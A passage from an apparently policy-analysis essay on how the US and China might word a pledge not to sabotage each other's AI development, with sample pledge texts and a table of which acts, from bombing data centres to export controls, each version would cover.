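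The two governments could make a broad text acceptable by keeping it vague. According to China's list of outcomes from the same 2015 summit, quoted in USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation*, they agreed that expanding trade in technology and "avoiding measures that restrict it are critical to sustaining positive momentum" in their economic relations. That sentence contains no commitment, so the chip controls that Washington imposed seven years later did not clearly break it.

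### Drafting between the extremes

A closed list would name each forbidden act, such as bombing a data centre, deleting a model or slowing a training cluster, and permit everything else. Both sides would know fairly precisely what they had promised. But the list would leave the kind of gap that Germany used at Ypres, and such gaps would open quickly as AI changed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing conditions for relaxing limits on AI training. A condition that is easy to check tends to be a poor measure of what the parties care about. The governments could review the list every year, but either could veto an addition.

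A general clause would forbid any act that impairs the other side's AI systems and give examples. It would cover methods that nobody had thought of when the governments signed. But with no court to interpret it, each government would decide for itself whether a new act resembled the examples. Listing permitted acts, such as refusing a licence or reading an engineer's messages, would probably prevent as many quarrels as listing forbidden ones.

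Dividing the pledge into tiers would keep a small breach from excusing a large one. The governments could promise never to destroy each other's AI facilities, promise not to interfere with working systems, and agree only to consult about hidden access. They would also agree that a breach of one promise does not release the other side from a stricter one. A government whose cluster had been slowed could then respond without treating data centres as legitimate targets.

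Such a text would be more complicated and take longer to negotiate, and a duty merely to consult could look like permission. The American and Soviet arms treaties also had complicated rules, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that those treaties involved only two parties and limited what each built in peacetime. A non-sabotage pledge would also have two parties, but it would matter most in a crisis, so its strictest promise should be the simplest.

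If a clause excluded trade measures from the pledge, Washington could sign without changing its export controls, and neither side would be in breach on the first day. Beijing would object that the clause protected the main American weapon. The clause could also become a loophole, because a government that switched off chips in Shanghai might call this enforcing an export control. The drafters could reduce that risk by limiting the clause to decisions about future supplies, so that it did not excuse impairing anything the other side already had.

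The governments could address Beijing's objection in a parallel statement on export controls. Each would explain the purpose of its controls and promise, for instance, to give notice of changes and not to make suppliers break existing service contracts. Sheehan proposes something similar for AI safety, where each country would act for its own reasons without waiting for a binding agreement. A parallel statement would give China something on the subject it raises most often. A dispute about chips would not formally affect the pledge, though it might in practice. Morrison reports that the 2018 trade dispute may have led to the suspension of the dialogue on hacking. Either government could also revise its own statement whenever its policy changed.

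Agreed lists of protected sites, like those that India and Pakistan exchange, would make clear which buildings the promise covered. The largest data centres are visible from space, so listing them would reveal little. But if a government left a secret site off the list, a rival might take that as permission to attack it. A list would therefore work better alongside a general rule than in place of one, identifying the sites that neither government could claim to have hit by mistake.

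Drafters could also require notice of withdrawal, so a frightened government would have to renounce the pledge openly before it acted. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits AI training, partly because developers have built a large data centre in about that time. Four months is also longer than the hypothetical 90-day training run. Nobody could force a government to wait, but one that attacked without giving notice could not credibly claim its promise had lapsed.

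### Three sample pledges

The samples below word each definition as a joint promise. To cover proxies, they borrow "knowingly support" from the 2015 text, so they share the weakness that the Boyusec case exposed.

Destruction-only:

> Neither government will destroy, permanently delete or permanently disable the other country's AI facilities, equipment, models or data, or knowingly support anyone who does.

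Interference:

> Neither government will impair the working of AI systems that the other country's developers already have, without the consent of the systems' operators, or knowingly support anyone who does. This includes secret and temporary impairment.

Hindrance:

> Neither government will take any action meant to slow the other country's AI development, or knowingly support anyone who does. Such actions include refusing to sell goods or services.

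The table shows what these texts cover when read literally. "Not covered" means only that the act would not break the pledge; other laws may still forbid it. In the last column, "covered" is based on the assumption that the intent to slow the rival is plain from the act.

| Act | Destruction-only | Interference | Hindrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a working data centre | Covered | Covered | Covered |
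| Bombing a half-built data centre | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Secretly slowing a training cluster for a time | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Planting a dormant fault in a model | Only if it permanently disables the model | Unclear until triggered | Covered |
| Secretly weakening chips before delivery | Only if the damage is permanent | Probably, once in use | Covered |
| Keeping hidden access to a network | Not covered | Not until used to disrupt | Unclear |
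| Copying model weights | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not |
| Distilling a model | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not |
| Killing or kidnapping researchers | Not covered | Probably not | Covered |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | Not covered | Probably not | Depends on intent |
| Refusing visas or imposing exit bans | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on intent |
| Refusing to sell chips | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on intent |
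| Making a foreign company cut off rented chips | Not covered | Unclear | Depends on intent |
| Making a supplier break a service contract | Not covered | Covered | Depends on intent |
| Requiring disclosed location checks | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on intent |
| Remotely disabling lawfully sold chips | Only if permanent | Covered | Depends on intent |
| Remotely disabling smuggled chips during a run | Only if permanent | Covered | Depends on intent |

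Drafters could fix much of the interference column by adding separate clauses on goods altered before delivery, altered models, coercion of researchers and half-built data centres.

The hindrance column is much harder to fix, because the definition and eight of the column's verdicts depend on intent. If the drafters removed intent from the definition, the pledge would forbid anything that happened to slow the other country's AI, including outbidding its developers for chips.
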